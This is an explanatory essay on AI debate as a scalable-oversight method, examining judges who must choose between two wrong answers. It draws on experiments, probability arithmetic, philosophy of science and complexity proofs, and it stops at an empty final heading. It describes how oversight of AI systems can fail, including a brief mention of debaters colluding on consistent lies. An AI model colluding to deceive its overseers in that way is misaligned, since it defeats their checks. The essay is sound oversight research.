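# Relative judgment in AI debate when every debater is wrong

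## How AI debate works and when no debater is right

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people responsible for them. Two systems argue about a question in front of a judge, who can be a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge picks the side that made the better case. Developers can train both systems by rewarding the winner. Over many rounds, the systems should learn to give answers that hold up under criticism. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* while working at OpenAI. It is part of scalable oversight, research on how a weaker supervisor can reliably check a stronger system.

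In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models, people rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model toward outputs they rate highly. If the raters cannot tell a true answer from a false one, the model learns to sound right. *AI safety via debate* (2018), an OpenAI blog post that shares the paper's title, gives two examples of agents whose behaviour a human may not understand well enough to rate: those that work in computer security and those that coordinate large sets of industrial robots. The post suggests letting a second AI point out flaws in the first one's behaviour, much as a jury hears expert witnesses on both sides.

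A judge can only choose between the cases the debaters present. If one debater defends the correct answer, picking the stronger case can mean picking that answer. In the both-wrong case, where a correct answer exists but neither debater defends it, the judge can follow every argument carefully, correctly identify the stronger side, and still endorse something false. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one of the researchers behind the debate experiments at New York University said it is "a little bit underexplored" how to choose between two wrong answers in a way that still pushes the model in the right direction.

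### The rules of the game

The simplest version of the game has five steps.

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater wins.
5. The payoff is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

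The judge also needs an instruction, and Irving and colleagues suggest something like "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Debaters pick their own answers in this version, so nobody has to lie. The exchange of arguments is mainly for training. After training, a user can stop after step 2 and take the answer, so a mistake that training failed to remove can reach the user with no opponent to object.

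The paper considers softening the zero-sum payoff by rewarding both debaters when both behave honestly. But nobody has a definition of honesty to build into the reward, so the two systems could collude on lies that sound consistent. A zero-sum payoff gives each debater a reason to expose the other. It also means that one of them always wins, even when both deserve to lose. A follow-up essay, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), does allow ties, though for the case where two strong debaters both tell the truth and so have nothing to dispute.

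### Why a weak judge might be enough

In the paper's running example, a person asks where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, says Alaska. The other, Bob, says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the person leans toward Bob. Alice then objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no further objection that could change the person's mind, she resigns and Bali wins.

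The person had not thought of the passport problem and did not know about the expedited service, but they only had to judge the last point in the exchange, which the debaters found for them. The considerations that bear on Alaska and Bali form a tree of points and counterpoints far too large to show anyone, and the debate follows a single path through it. That path is informative because both sides chose it while trying to win. If Alice had known a better objection, she would have used it. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where an amateur cannot evaluate a professional's move but can count the score at the end of a game.

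All of this depends on the paper's central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The paper treats this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Its first test used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were picked at random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar each committed to a digit and then took turns choosing pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time, even though the judge still saw only six pixels and the liar chose half of them.

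Human judges are harder to predict than a digit classifier. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes debate as an amplifier. It would help a judge who follows arguments well to decide harder questions, but it could worsen the decisions of a judge who likes having a bias confirmed.

The second condition is that at least one debater knows of the best answer. Irving and colleagues argue that if the person can rank any two destinations, a very short debate finds the best one, because whenever Alice names a second-rate place, Bob names a better one and wins. But suppose the best destination is Hawaii and neither debater thinks of it. The person correctly picks Bali over Alaska and still misses the best destination. Thinking of Hawaii late would not help either. Irving and colleagues say that if Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii in the middle of the debate, Bob should win, since Bali was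 a good enough reply to her original answer.

### Relative and absolute verdicts

A verdict for Bali over Alaska is a relative verdict, a judgment that one answer is better than another. An absolute verdict is a judgment that an answer is correct or incorrect (or, for a plan, safe or unsafe), regardless of the alternatives.

The digit experiment uses an exact rule for relative judgment. The classifier computes a score ℓ(*a*) for each digit *a* from the pixels it is shown. If the debaters have claimed the digits *a*₀ and *a*₁, the first debater wins when ℓ(*a*₀) > ℓ(*a*₁). The scores of the other eight digits don't affect the result. Suppose the image shows a 5 and the debaters claim 6 and 8. Even if 5 had by far the highest score, one of the two debaters would still win. This situation never arose in the experiment because the experimenters made one debater honest in every game.

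In some newer versions of debate, the judge gives an absolute verdict on one answer rather than choosing between two. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google Gemini model on mathematics problems by having it act as both solver and critic. A weaker model judges whether the solver's final answer is correct, voting eight times. If six votes favour the solver, the solver receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The two still compete, but the judge can reject a wrong solution without endorsing another wrong one. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) use a similar format, called proposer-critic debate, in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In their version, the critic may agree with the proposer, and both can win or both can lose.

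Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, a format that has no opponent. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy in a study where people played every role. The judge had to choose between a right and a wrong answer to a question about a short story without reading the story. In a debate, two people who had read the story each defended one answer. In a consultancy, the judge questioned one person who had read it and who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Consultancy is a deliberate worst case of RLHF, because the adviser always tries to persuade and is no more likely to be right than wrong.

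Other researchers have since introduced two variants of consultancy. In open consultancy, the consultant picks which answer to defend. In double consultancy, the judge reads a separate case for each answer, but neither advocate responds to the other, so any gap between double consultancy and debate measures what refutation adds. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) uses double consultancy as a baseline. Consultancy also resembles ordinary chatbot use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge.

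### Honest debaters can be wrong

Papers on debate often use "honest debater" to mean the one who has the correct answer. This does little harm in an experiment, because the experimenter knows the correct answer and assigns the sides. Outside the laboratory, the difference between being honest and being correct matters. A debater is honest if it says only what it believes, and correct if what it says is true, so an honest debater can be mistaken. A debater can also be dishonest but correct, like a lawyer who argues that a client is innocent while wrongly believing the client is guilty.

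Having a model argue sincerely does not seem to help the judge much. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran open consultancies, in which a language model argued for the answer it had chosen itself. The weaker models acting as judges were about as convinced when that answer was wrong as when it was right.

The distinction also matters for judges' instructions. In *Writeup*, a report on OpenAI's debate experiments of late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues tell the judge to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest. They conclude from this that the judge can take any claim both debaters agree on as true. That follows only if the honest debater is also right about the claim. They could reasonably assume this in their experiments because they picked physics problems that their debaters understood deeply.

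After the researcher Samuel Bowman's talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023), an audience member asked what happens if both systems are confidently wrong about something where safety matters, because both are missing the right theory. One system might make a case that looks fine and the other might find no counterargument, even though neither is lying. Bowman replied that the judge has to verify the evidence and the logic directly and not settle for the side that does the better job, which in effect asks the judge for an absolute verdict.

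### How both sides come to be wrong

The clearest cases of both debaters being wrong come from open questions. Asked for the capital of Australia, one debater might say Sydney and the other Melbourne, when the answer is Canberra. It also happens on harder tasks, such as when two models each write a program and both programs fail the tests. Elasky and Nakasako ran debates of this kind, in which debaters could give any solution and the judge could fail both. They call the rounds where both solutions are wrong the "both-wrong" regime. How often it can arise depends heavily on the task. With GPT-5-mini as the debater, both solutions were correct in 82% of rounds on a set of programming tasks but in only 44% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, the figure on the puzzles was 6%. At least one solution was wrong in the remaining rounds, and because Qwen3-8B did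 so poorly, both were presumably wrong in many of its rounds.

A debate over a multiple-choice question has no correct side when both options under debate are wrong. Barnes and colleagues used a puzzle about an ice cube with a large air bubble inside, floating in water. When the ice melts, does the water level fall, stay the same or rise? It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the bubble weighs almost nothing, so a debate between "falls" and "rises" has no correct side. Two options drawn at random from a question with *k* options would both be wrong with probability (*k* − 2)/*k*, which is one third for this puzzle and one half for a question with four options. Michael and colleagues instead paired the correct option with the most tempting wrong one from each set of four, and the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues paired it with a random wrong one.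 Both designs always include the correct option, so their accuracy figures don't measure how judges behave when both debaters are wrong.

Sometimes the question itself contains a false presupposition. Asked "In what year did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?", one debater might say 1925 and the other 1929, when the correct response is that he won only one. This is a worse problem than a pair of wrong capitals, because neither debater has a reason to attack the presupposition. Doing so would refute its own answer along with its opponent's, and a debater that abandons its opening answer loses. A judge who follows the rule from the OpenAI experiments would make the problem worse by taking the second prize as established, since both debaters agree that there was one.

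A debater can also hold the right answer and defend it with false arguments. Suppose the question is whether 91 is prime. One debater says no, because 91 is divisible by 3. The other says yes and points out that 91 is not divisible by 3. The second debater is right about 3 but wrong that 91 is prime, since 91 is 7 × 13. This is not strictly a case where both debaters are wrong, because one defends the correct answer, but the judge hears no good reason to believe it. Irving and colleagues let a debater win by exposing a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, so under their standard the correct answer loses. If the judge already suspects that 91 is composite and votes for "no", the first debater wins with a bad argument. Kenton and colleagues accept a version of this in their 2026 training runs, where the judge rules on the final answer and not on the reasoning.

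When debaters propose actions, they may all leave out a safe option. Suppose a hospital finds an intruder in its computer network. One debater wants to cut power to every server, including those that intensive care depends on. The other wants to give an untested AI agent full control of all systems. Isolating the infected machines would be safe, but neither debater proposes it. The judge can still say which plan is less bad, and someone may then carry it out.

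### Contrary and contradictory answers

Two debaters can both be wrong if their answers are what logic calls contraries, which cannot both be true but can both be false. "The water level rises" and "the water level falls" are contraries, as are Sydney and Melbourne, or Alaska and Bali as the best place to go. If the answers are contradictories, such as "the water level changes" and "the water level does not change", exactly one of them must be true, so one debater must be right.

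Most debate experiments use contraries, statements that can't both be true but can both be false, and rely on an answer key to make sure that one of them is true. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, wrote a hundred pairs of statements about science and technology. In one pair, United States policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s either restricted an existing market or focused on exploratory research. Both statements could have been false, but the researchers made sure that one was true. Cao and Zhao (2025), in *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, use debates to test how capable models are. They give one side the official answer to defend, partly because a fully open format could amplify the judge's biases when both sides are wrong. People who want to supervise a system that knows more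 than they do have no official answer to give either side.

However, they can turn any proposed answer into a yes-or-no question. Instead of "Where should I go?", they debate "Is Bali the best place to go?" One side must then be right, even if nobody involved knows the best answer. The difference between relative and absolute verdicts also disappears, because preferring "no" to "yes" means judging that the answer is no. But if "no" wins, the person learns only that Bali isn't the best place. Proposer-critic debate makes the same tradeoff, because the critic doesn't have to supply a better answer.

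When a yes-or-no question has a false presupposition, one side is guaranteed to be right only if "no" is a bare denial. Consider "Did Einstein's second Nobel Prize honour relativity?" Einstein won only one Nobel Prize, so "no" is true if it means only that it is not true that he won a second prize for relativity. But a debater assigned to "no" may well argue that the second prize was for something else, and then both sides are saying false things.

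### A true position can still have a poor defender

So assigning yes to one debater and no to the other guarantees that one of them defends the true answer. That debater can still lose, as the one who correctly argued "no" did in the debate about 91.

This happens even to skilled people with the evidence in front of them. Michael and colleagues recruited university debaters, gave them the full story and always assigned one of them the correct answer. When judges got the answer wrong, 46% of the errors occurred because that debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. Michael and colleagues expect such errors to become rarer as debaters improve. That is plausible for reading comprehension, where the evidence is on the page, but less reassuring for questions at the edge of what the debaters know.

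A stronger debater can beat a weaker one that is defending the correct answer. Cao and Zhao had the small model Mistral 7B defend official answers against the much stronger DeepSeek V3, before a judge who did not know which answers were official. Mistral won 10% of the time, even though it had been given the correct answers and the rules awarded it the win if five rounds produced no clear winner. Cao and Zhao consider this a success because they want the stronger model to win, but in oversight it would mean that the judge endorsed the wrong answer 90% of the time.

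Irving and colleagues propose to remedy unequal skill by letting a model debate a copy of itself. That removes the mismatch but does not make the true side's case easy to see. Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 on both sides, with instructions that kept one debater to a true statement and the other to a false one. The share of human judges who picked the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy brought no improvement. Debate helped these judges, about half of whom started with a false belief about the general topic, but roughly four in ten still picked the false statement when the true one was available.

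Copies of a model also share blind spots. Barnes and colleagues describe a debater who knows that the opponent's long argument contains a mistake, but neither debater can find it. The researchers' rules counted an argument as correct if the other side failed to show a flaw in it, so the debater with the true position lost.

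## What a choice between two answers says about either one

Suppose a judge has to choose between answers A and B to a hard question. Given what the judge knows, A has a 5% chance of being right and B has a 2% chance. The remaining 93% covers answers that neither debater offered. The judge should choose A because it is two and a half times as likely to be right as B, even though A is 95% likely to be wrong.

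Now suppose the judge assumes that one side is right, much as Barnes and colleagues told their judges to assume that at least one debater was honest. The judge drops the 93% and rescales the other two probabilities so that they add up to one:

P(A is right, given that A or B is right) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.02) = 5/7 ≈ 71%

The real probability that A is correct is 5%. A judge who reports 71% has reasoned properly from the assumption that one of the two answers is correct, but that assumption had a 93% chance of being false.

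The 71% reflects only the ratio between the two answers. Very different situations produce the same report:

| A is right | B is right | Neither is right | Report for A if the judge assumes one side is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 28% | 2% | 71% |
| 25% | 10% | 65% | 71% |
| 5% | 2% | 93% | 71% |
| 0.5% | 0.2% | 99.3% | 71% |

To find the probability that A is right, the judge has to multiply the report by the chance that one of the debaters is right. In the third row, that is 5/7 × 7% = 5%. With a report of 71%, A is more likely right than wrong only if the chance that one of the debaters is right is above 70%, and the comparison doesn't show whether it is.

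Refuting an opponent also supports a debater's own answer less than it seems to. Suppose A's debater proves that B is wrong, with an argument that has no other bearing on A. A judge who assumed that one side was right moves from 71% to 100% for A. A judge who kept the other answers in mind spreads B's 2% proportionally over the remaining answers, so A rises only from 5% to 0.05/0.98, or about 5.1%.

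If a judge correctly ranks answer A as more likely than answer B, then B is probably wrong. A and B can't both be right, so their probabilities add up to at most 100%, and the less likely answer must be below 50%. The ranking doesn't establish whether A is probably right or probably wrong.

### Scores that measure only differences

Developers who train models on human choices usually work with scores rather than probabilities. They collect many choices between pairs of answers and fit a score to each answer, most often with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If *s*A and *s*B are the scores of the two answers, the model sets

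P(A preferred to B) = σ(*s*A − *s*B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*A − *s*B))

Here σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The formula gives 0.88 whenever A scores 2 points more than B, whether their scores are 3 and 1 or −3 and −5. If positive scores meant "good" and negative scores meant "bad", both answers would be good in the first case and bad in the second, but the raters' choices would look the same.

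RLHF commonly relies on this formula. Developers train a reward model, which stands in for the human raters, to score the answers people preferred above the ones they rejected. The training loss for each pair, −log σ(*s*W − *s*L), depends only on the difference between the preferred answer's score, *s*W, and the rejected answer's score, *s*L. Adding the same constant to every score for a given prompt therefore leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states as a proposition.

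More comparisons would measure the gaps between answers more precisely, but all the scores could still shift up or down together. Statisticians fix their position by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for example, requires the scores to add up to zero. Under that rule, the pairs (3, 1) and (−3, −5) both become (1, −1), which erases any difference in quality between the pairs. For the same reason, a raw score is not the probability that an answer is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that converting one into the other takes a separate calibration step.

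Not knowing how good either answer is matters when a system generates several answers and passes on the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N sampling. On hard prompts, the top answer may only be the least bad. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, found that the number of selected answers that fell short of a minimum standard more than doubled as N went from 1 to 32. They let raters reject every candidate, which fixes the zero point so that a positive score means "better than nothing".

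Comparisons are still a good way to collect judgments, and often better than ratings. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) asked six language models how hard the questions in two medical licensing exams were. Each model rated every question from 0 to 100 and also picked the harder question in thousands of pairs. The researchers converted these choices into Bradley-Terry scores. For the best model, the pairwise scores had a rank correlation with real difficulty of 0.424 on one exam and 0.439 on the other, compared with 0.349 and 0.411 for its ratings. Pairwise scores beat ratings for all six models on the first exam and for five of the six on the second.

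But those scores showed only the questions' relative difficulty. To predict actual difficulty, Xiong and colleagues fitted a further model to questions whose difficulty they already knew from real candidates. People supervising a debate could do something similar with questions they know the answers to. They would have to assume that the debaters are right about as often on questions nobody can check, even though those questions are presumably harder.

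### The digit experiment

In Irving and colleagues' digit game, ignoring most of the possible answers helped the judge a great deal because one debater always had the right answer.

"AI safety via debate" trained one judge on six non-black pixels per image and another on four, and kept both fixed during the game. The debaters could see the whole image. They couldn't lie about a pixel but could choose misleading ones. A search program chose their moves, simulating 10,000 continuations of the game before each one and checking how the judge would score the results.

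Irving and colleagues tried two sets of rules. With commitment, the liar named a false digit before the first pixel was revealed, and the judge compared only the two claimed digits. For each image, the honest debater played a separate game against each of the nine possible lies, and the liar won the image if any lie succeeded. Without commitment, the liar did not name a digit, the judge picked the highest of all ten scores, and any wrong digit counted as a win for the liar.

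| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Honest debater wins, no commitment | Honest debater wins, commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

Commitment helps because the honest debater knows which lie to refute. If the image is a 5 and the liar has said 6, the honest debater can look for pixels that distinguish a 5 from a 6. Without commitment, the honest debater has to use the same small number of pixels to make 5 look more likely than all nine other digits, and the liar can switch between false digits during the game.

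The order of play also mattered much less with commitment. Without commitment, the honest debater in the four-pixel game won 51.0% of the time when moving first and 68.4% when moving second. With commitment, it won 83.8% and 86.7% of the time. The lies that still worked were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, and 5s were particularly easy to pass off as 8s, and 4s as 9s. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that debaters could reveal only non-black pixels. Without this rule, an honest debater could have disproved an 8 by revealing a black pixel where an 8 would have a stroke.

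In the earlier case, one debater claims that a 5 is an 8 and the other claims it is a 6. Suppose that after six pixels the judge's scores correspond to a probability of 80% for 5, 6% for 8 and 2% for 6, with 12% spread over the other seven digits. The judge picks 8 as the winner because 6% is more than 2%. If asked for a probability, it would give 8 a 75% chance, since 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the same result, because the two scores differ by the logarithm of 3, about 1.1, and σ(1.1) is 0.75. The judge's scores give 8 only a 6% chance and put 5 far ahead, but the rule for choosing a winner only compares 8 with 6.

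A judge using all ten scores would have answered 5. Restricting the judge to the two claimed digits raised accuracy from 74.4% to 88.9% when one debater was right, but it would reduce accuracy to zero here, where both debaters are wrong, whatever pixels they revealed. If the experimenters had drawn the two claims at random from the ten digits, both would have been wrong in 36 of the 45 possible pairs, and no judge restricted to the claimed digits could have scored above 20%.

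Even the ten-way rule might not lead the judge to the right answer, because the debaters choose the evidence. If one defends 8 and the other defends 6, each benefits from showing pixels that fit its own digit better than its opponent's, and neither gains by showing what distinguishes a 5. The pixels are real, so they may point to 5 anyway, but without any games in which both debaters defend wrong answers, nobody knows how often this would happen.

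### The best of a bad lot

Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, raised a similar problem for scientific reasoning in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). He criticized inference to the best explanation, the practice of believing a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do.

1. Scientists can compare only the hypotheses that somebody has thought of, and they infer the best of those.
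2. The truth may be a hypothesis that nobody has thought of.
3. Believing a hypothesis means considering it more likely to be true than not.
4. So before they can believe the best available hypothesis, scientists need a reason to think that the truth is probably among the available ones, and comparing them doesn't provide it.

Unless the right answer is likely to be among those we compare, van Fraassen wrote, "our selection may well be the best of a bad lot." As in the opening example, if there is only a 7% chance that either answer is right, no ranking of the two can make A more likely true than false.

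Peter Lipton, a defender of inference to the best explanation, restated the argument in *Is the Best Good Enough?* (1993) in order to attack it. His version has two premises. The ranking premise is that scientists are very good at telling which of their theories is most likely to be true, but that their tests don't reveal how likely it is. The no-privilege premise is that they have no reason to think their ways of coming up with theories tend to produce true ones. Lipton compares believing the best theory on this basis to expecting a runner to win Olympic gold just because they are the fastest miler in Britain.

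Lipton also explains why a ranking is sometimes not enough. A doctor deciding whether to give a drug with serious side effects needs to know how likely it is to work, and learning that every other drug is less likely to work doesn't help much. Researchers have the same problem when they decide whether to develop their best theory or look for a better one.

These philosophers were writing about science, so applying their arguments to a debate judge is only an analogy. Scientists usually rank hypotheses they came up with themselves, while a debate judge ranks answers from debaters who want to win. Those answers also needn't be explanations. These differences affect how well each reply applies to debate.

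### Lipton's first reply: compare a theory with its negation

Lipton argues that scientists don't need to think of every possible theory, only to compare a theory with its negation, because one of the two must be true. If scientists can rank theories reliably, as in the first premise, they can tell which one is true and so evaluate the theory absolutely.

A sceptic might respond that scientists can rank contraries but not contradictories. Lipton answers that the first ability implies the second. Suppose scientists rank theory T2 above a contrary theory T1. If T2 is true, T1 is false, so "T1 is false" is at least as probable as T2. They must therefore rank "T1 is false" above T1. The sceptic might also say that the negation will nearly always win and is usually the boring option, since "some planets don't move in ellipses" tells us much less than "all planets move in ellipses". Lipton replies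 that this is a different complaint, namely that scientists rarely come up with the truth, and that in practice they often do rank interesting claims above their negations.

Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* (2017), finds two faults with this. First, a negation usually explains nothing. If someone comes home to a broken lock, overturned furniture and missing valuables, "there was a break-in" explains all of this and "there was no break-in" explains none of it. A rule that favours the better explanation would always choose the break-in, and would favour almost any explanation over its negation. Second, Lipton's argument about contraries supports a conclusion only about the losing theory. A detective who finds a more plausible suspect can dismiss the previous one, but the new suspect may also be innocent.

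The second fault applies fully to a debate judge. It matches the arithmetic, in which ranking A above B shows that B is probably wrong but doesn't change how likely A is to be right. The first fault applies only in part, because a debater who denies the break-in can attack the evidence for it, for instance by pointing out that the alarm never went off, and the judge can weigh that without hearing another explanation. A judge who prefers the fuller story may still choose the break-in, because a bare denial leaves the broken lock unexplained.

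So Lipton's reply works better for debate than for inference to the best explanation, provided that the people running the debate set an answer against its negation. In the opening example, the judge would then compare 5% with 95% and reject A, a comparison that a debate between A and B doesn't include. Rejecting A is a boring verdict in Lipton's sense, but it keeps the judge from endorsing a wrong answer.

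### Lipton's second reply: good ranking needs true beliefs

Lipton's other reply is more ambitious. Scientists rank new theories by using theories they already accept to understand their instruments and judge what is plausible. If those background theories were badly wrong, the rankings would be too. But the background theories were once new, and scientists chose them by the same process of proposing and ranking. So if scientists rank reliably now, their earlier winners must have been largely true, which means the truth was often among the theories they proposed. The ranking premise thus contradicts the no-privilege premise. Lipton thinks the same holds for scientists who are only moderately reliable. If two communities are equally careful but one has only ever thought of wildly false theories, that one will also be worse at ranking new theories.

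Dellsén replies that "reliable" has two meanings here. It can mean that scientists rank theories in line with their evidence, which they can do even if their background theories are false, because evidence can mislead. Or it can mean that they rank theories by how close they are to the truth. That would indeed require a largely true background, but van Fraassen has no reason to grant that scientists can rank theories this way. When Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents drift, the evidence arguably favoured the view that they stay put, and it turned in his favour only in the 1950s or 1960s. Geologists who ranked his theory second were following their evidence, even though his theory was closer to the truth. Dellsén also doubts that van Fraassen must accept that scientists arrived at their background theories through inference to the best explanation.

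Lipton's argument fails at a different step when applied to a debate judge. It assumes that the same people propose theories, rank them and build on the winners, but a judge's background knowledge comes from schooling or training data, while the answers come from the debaters. The digit classifier had excellent background knowledge because it had learned from a large set of correctly labelled digits. Yet if one debater claims that a picture of a 5 shows an 8 and the other claims it shows a 6, both claims are false regardless of what the classifier has learned.

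Part of Lipton's conclusion still holds. A judge who knows enough to rank two answers well often knows enough to notice that both are bad. In the worked example, the classifier gave 5 a high score, but the rule of the game discarded it. A human judge who can tell that Sydney is a worse answer than Melbourne may also remember that the capital of Australia is Canberra. Such knowledge is least likely to help where debate is most needed, on questions far beyond the judge. There, most of what the judge knows about the answers comes from the debaters, and if neither mentions the truth, the judge may have nothing to check their answers against.

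Developers could also recreate the loop with bad results if they used the verdicts of earlier debates as established facts in later ones, or trained new judges on them. Each false winner would then become part of the background for the next ranking. Stathis Psillos also replied to van Fraassen, and according to Dellsén his reply is closely related to Lipton's second one. Van Fraassen and three co-authors rejected Psillos's reply in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997).

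### Blaming the inputs, or changing the conclusion

Jonah Schupbach argued in 2014 that van Fraassen blames the inference for a fault in its inputs. Any form of reasoning, including deduction, can lead to a false conclusion if it starts from bad inputs. On this view, inference to the best explanation works if it gives good results when one of the hypotheses is true.

Dellsén answers with a story about missing cheese. Someone hears scratching and small footsteps in the wall, and the cheese disappears. They think of only three explanations: an elaborate prank, a hallucination combined with memory loss, or cheese that has come to life. The prank is the best of the three. All the premises of the inference are true, including that the prank is the best explanation considered so far, but the conclusion is very improbable because the person never thought of a mouse. A valid deduction can't go from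 true premises to an improbable conclusion in this way.

Dellsén adds that some terrible reasoning would meet Schupbach's standard. If a source has proposed ten hypotheses, nine have turned out to be false, and we may assume that at least one of the ten is true, then the tenth must be true. Under that assumption, the worse the source's record gets, the more we should trust its last remaining hypothesis. A judge who assumes that one debater is right reasons the same way when they treat the refutation of B as proof of A.

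Schupbach's point still has some value for diagnosing what went wrong in a debate. If both answers are wrong, the judge may have compared them correctly, so the people in charge should look at where the answers came from before they replace the judge. But they also have to decide what to do with the verdict, because "A made a better case than B" can be true when A is false.

Other philosophers accept the objection and change the inference. One popular proposal, from Alan Musgrave, is to infer the best explanation only if it is good enough. Lipton too suggests that a more accurate name might be "Inference to the Best Explanation if the Best is Sufficiently Good". Dellsén complains that nobody has worked out what "good enough" means, and debate designers who want judges to refuse weak answers have to decide what it means for them. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*,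 instead requires people to have certain justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations before they draw the inference, so they can draw it only fairly late in an inquiry. A judge who has just heard two debaters on an unfamiliar subject would rarely meet this requirement.

Dellsén proposes weakening the conclusion. The best available hypothesis becomes a working hypothesis, the one to investigate next, but nobody has to believe it. This suits some debates, such as one about which of two explanations for a software fault to test first. If both are wrong, the test will probably reveal it, though some time will be lost. The proposal is much less useful to the hospital with an intruder in its network, where trying the winning plan could mean cutting the power to intensive care.

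## Why the formal guarantees need one honest debater

Van Fraassen and his critics disagreed about whether scientists may assume that the truth is among the theories they compare. Computer scientists who prove theorems about debate openly make a stronger assumption, that at least one debater argues for the true answer and makes no mistakes. They usually call such a debater "honest". If neither debater is honest in this sense, the proofs don't apply.

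### Replacing the judge with a program

To prove results about debate, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, such as the square or the cube. Theorists use polynomial time as a stand-in for computation that is practical to run. The debaters in the model have unlimited computing power.

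A judge who answers a question *q* alone can solve only the problems in the class P, those that a polynomial-time program can solve. If one AI hands the judge a piece of evidence *x*, the judge can also settle problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check once someone has found them, like a completed sudoku. Adding an opponent gives the formula

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*)

which means that Alice can make some statement *x* such that, whatever Bob replies, the judge sides with her. Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in Go with a limit on turns is one example.

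For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer. This theorem is older than AI debate. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, credits the underlying result to Chandra and co-authors, who considered two players with unlimited computing power arguing before a polynomial-time referee. Later work that she surveys showed that if the players encode their moves suitably, the referee can pick the right winner after reading only a fixed number of bits of the transcript, however long the debate.

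All of this depends on optimal play. The formula describes what the best possible Alice could do. A real Alice may never find the winning *x*, and then the judge can reject a true statement.

### Two wrong counts of the primes

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a debate about how many primes there are up to some large number. The judge can check whether any single number is prime but can't check them all.

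1. Alice states the total and how many of the primes fall in each half of the range.
2. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two half counts must be wrong too. Bob points to the half that he says is wrong.
3. Alice splits that half's count in two, and Bob chooses again.
4. They continue until they reach a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

For a range of a billion numbers, this takes about 30 halvings and one check. If Alice gives the true counts throughout, Bob cannot win. If her total is false and Bob knows the true counts, he can trace her error to a number she has misclassified.

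Now suppose both debaters are wrong. There are 8 primes up to 20, 4 in the lower half (2, 3, 5, 7) and 4 in the upper half (11, 13, 17, 19). Alice claims 5 + 4 = 9, and Bob claims 4 + 3 = 7. They disagree about both halves, so the debate can focus on either one.

| Range in dispute | Alice | Bob | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lower half: 1–10** | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 6–10 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
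| 9 | prime | not prime | not prime |
| **Upper half: 11–20** | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 16–20 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 19–20 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 19 | prime | not prime | prime |

If the debate goes into the lower half, the judge sees that 9 is 3 × 3, Bob wins, and the judge accepts a total of 7. If it goes into the upper half, the judge confirms that 19 is prime, Alice wins, and the judge accepts 9. Both totals are false, even though the judge's only check is correct each time.

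The original rules are a little safer, because Bob only challenges Alice's total without offering his own. If he attacks the lower half and wins, the judge correctly concludes that 9 is wrong. But if he attacks the upper half, Alice defends a correct count there, and her false total stands. A judge who followed both halves would find both errors, but doing so at every level means checking all 20 numbers, which is the work debate is meant to spare the judge.

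### Completeness and soundness

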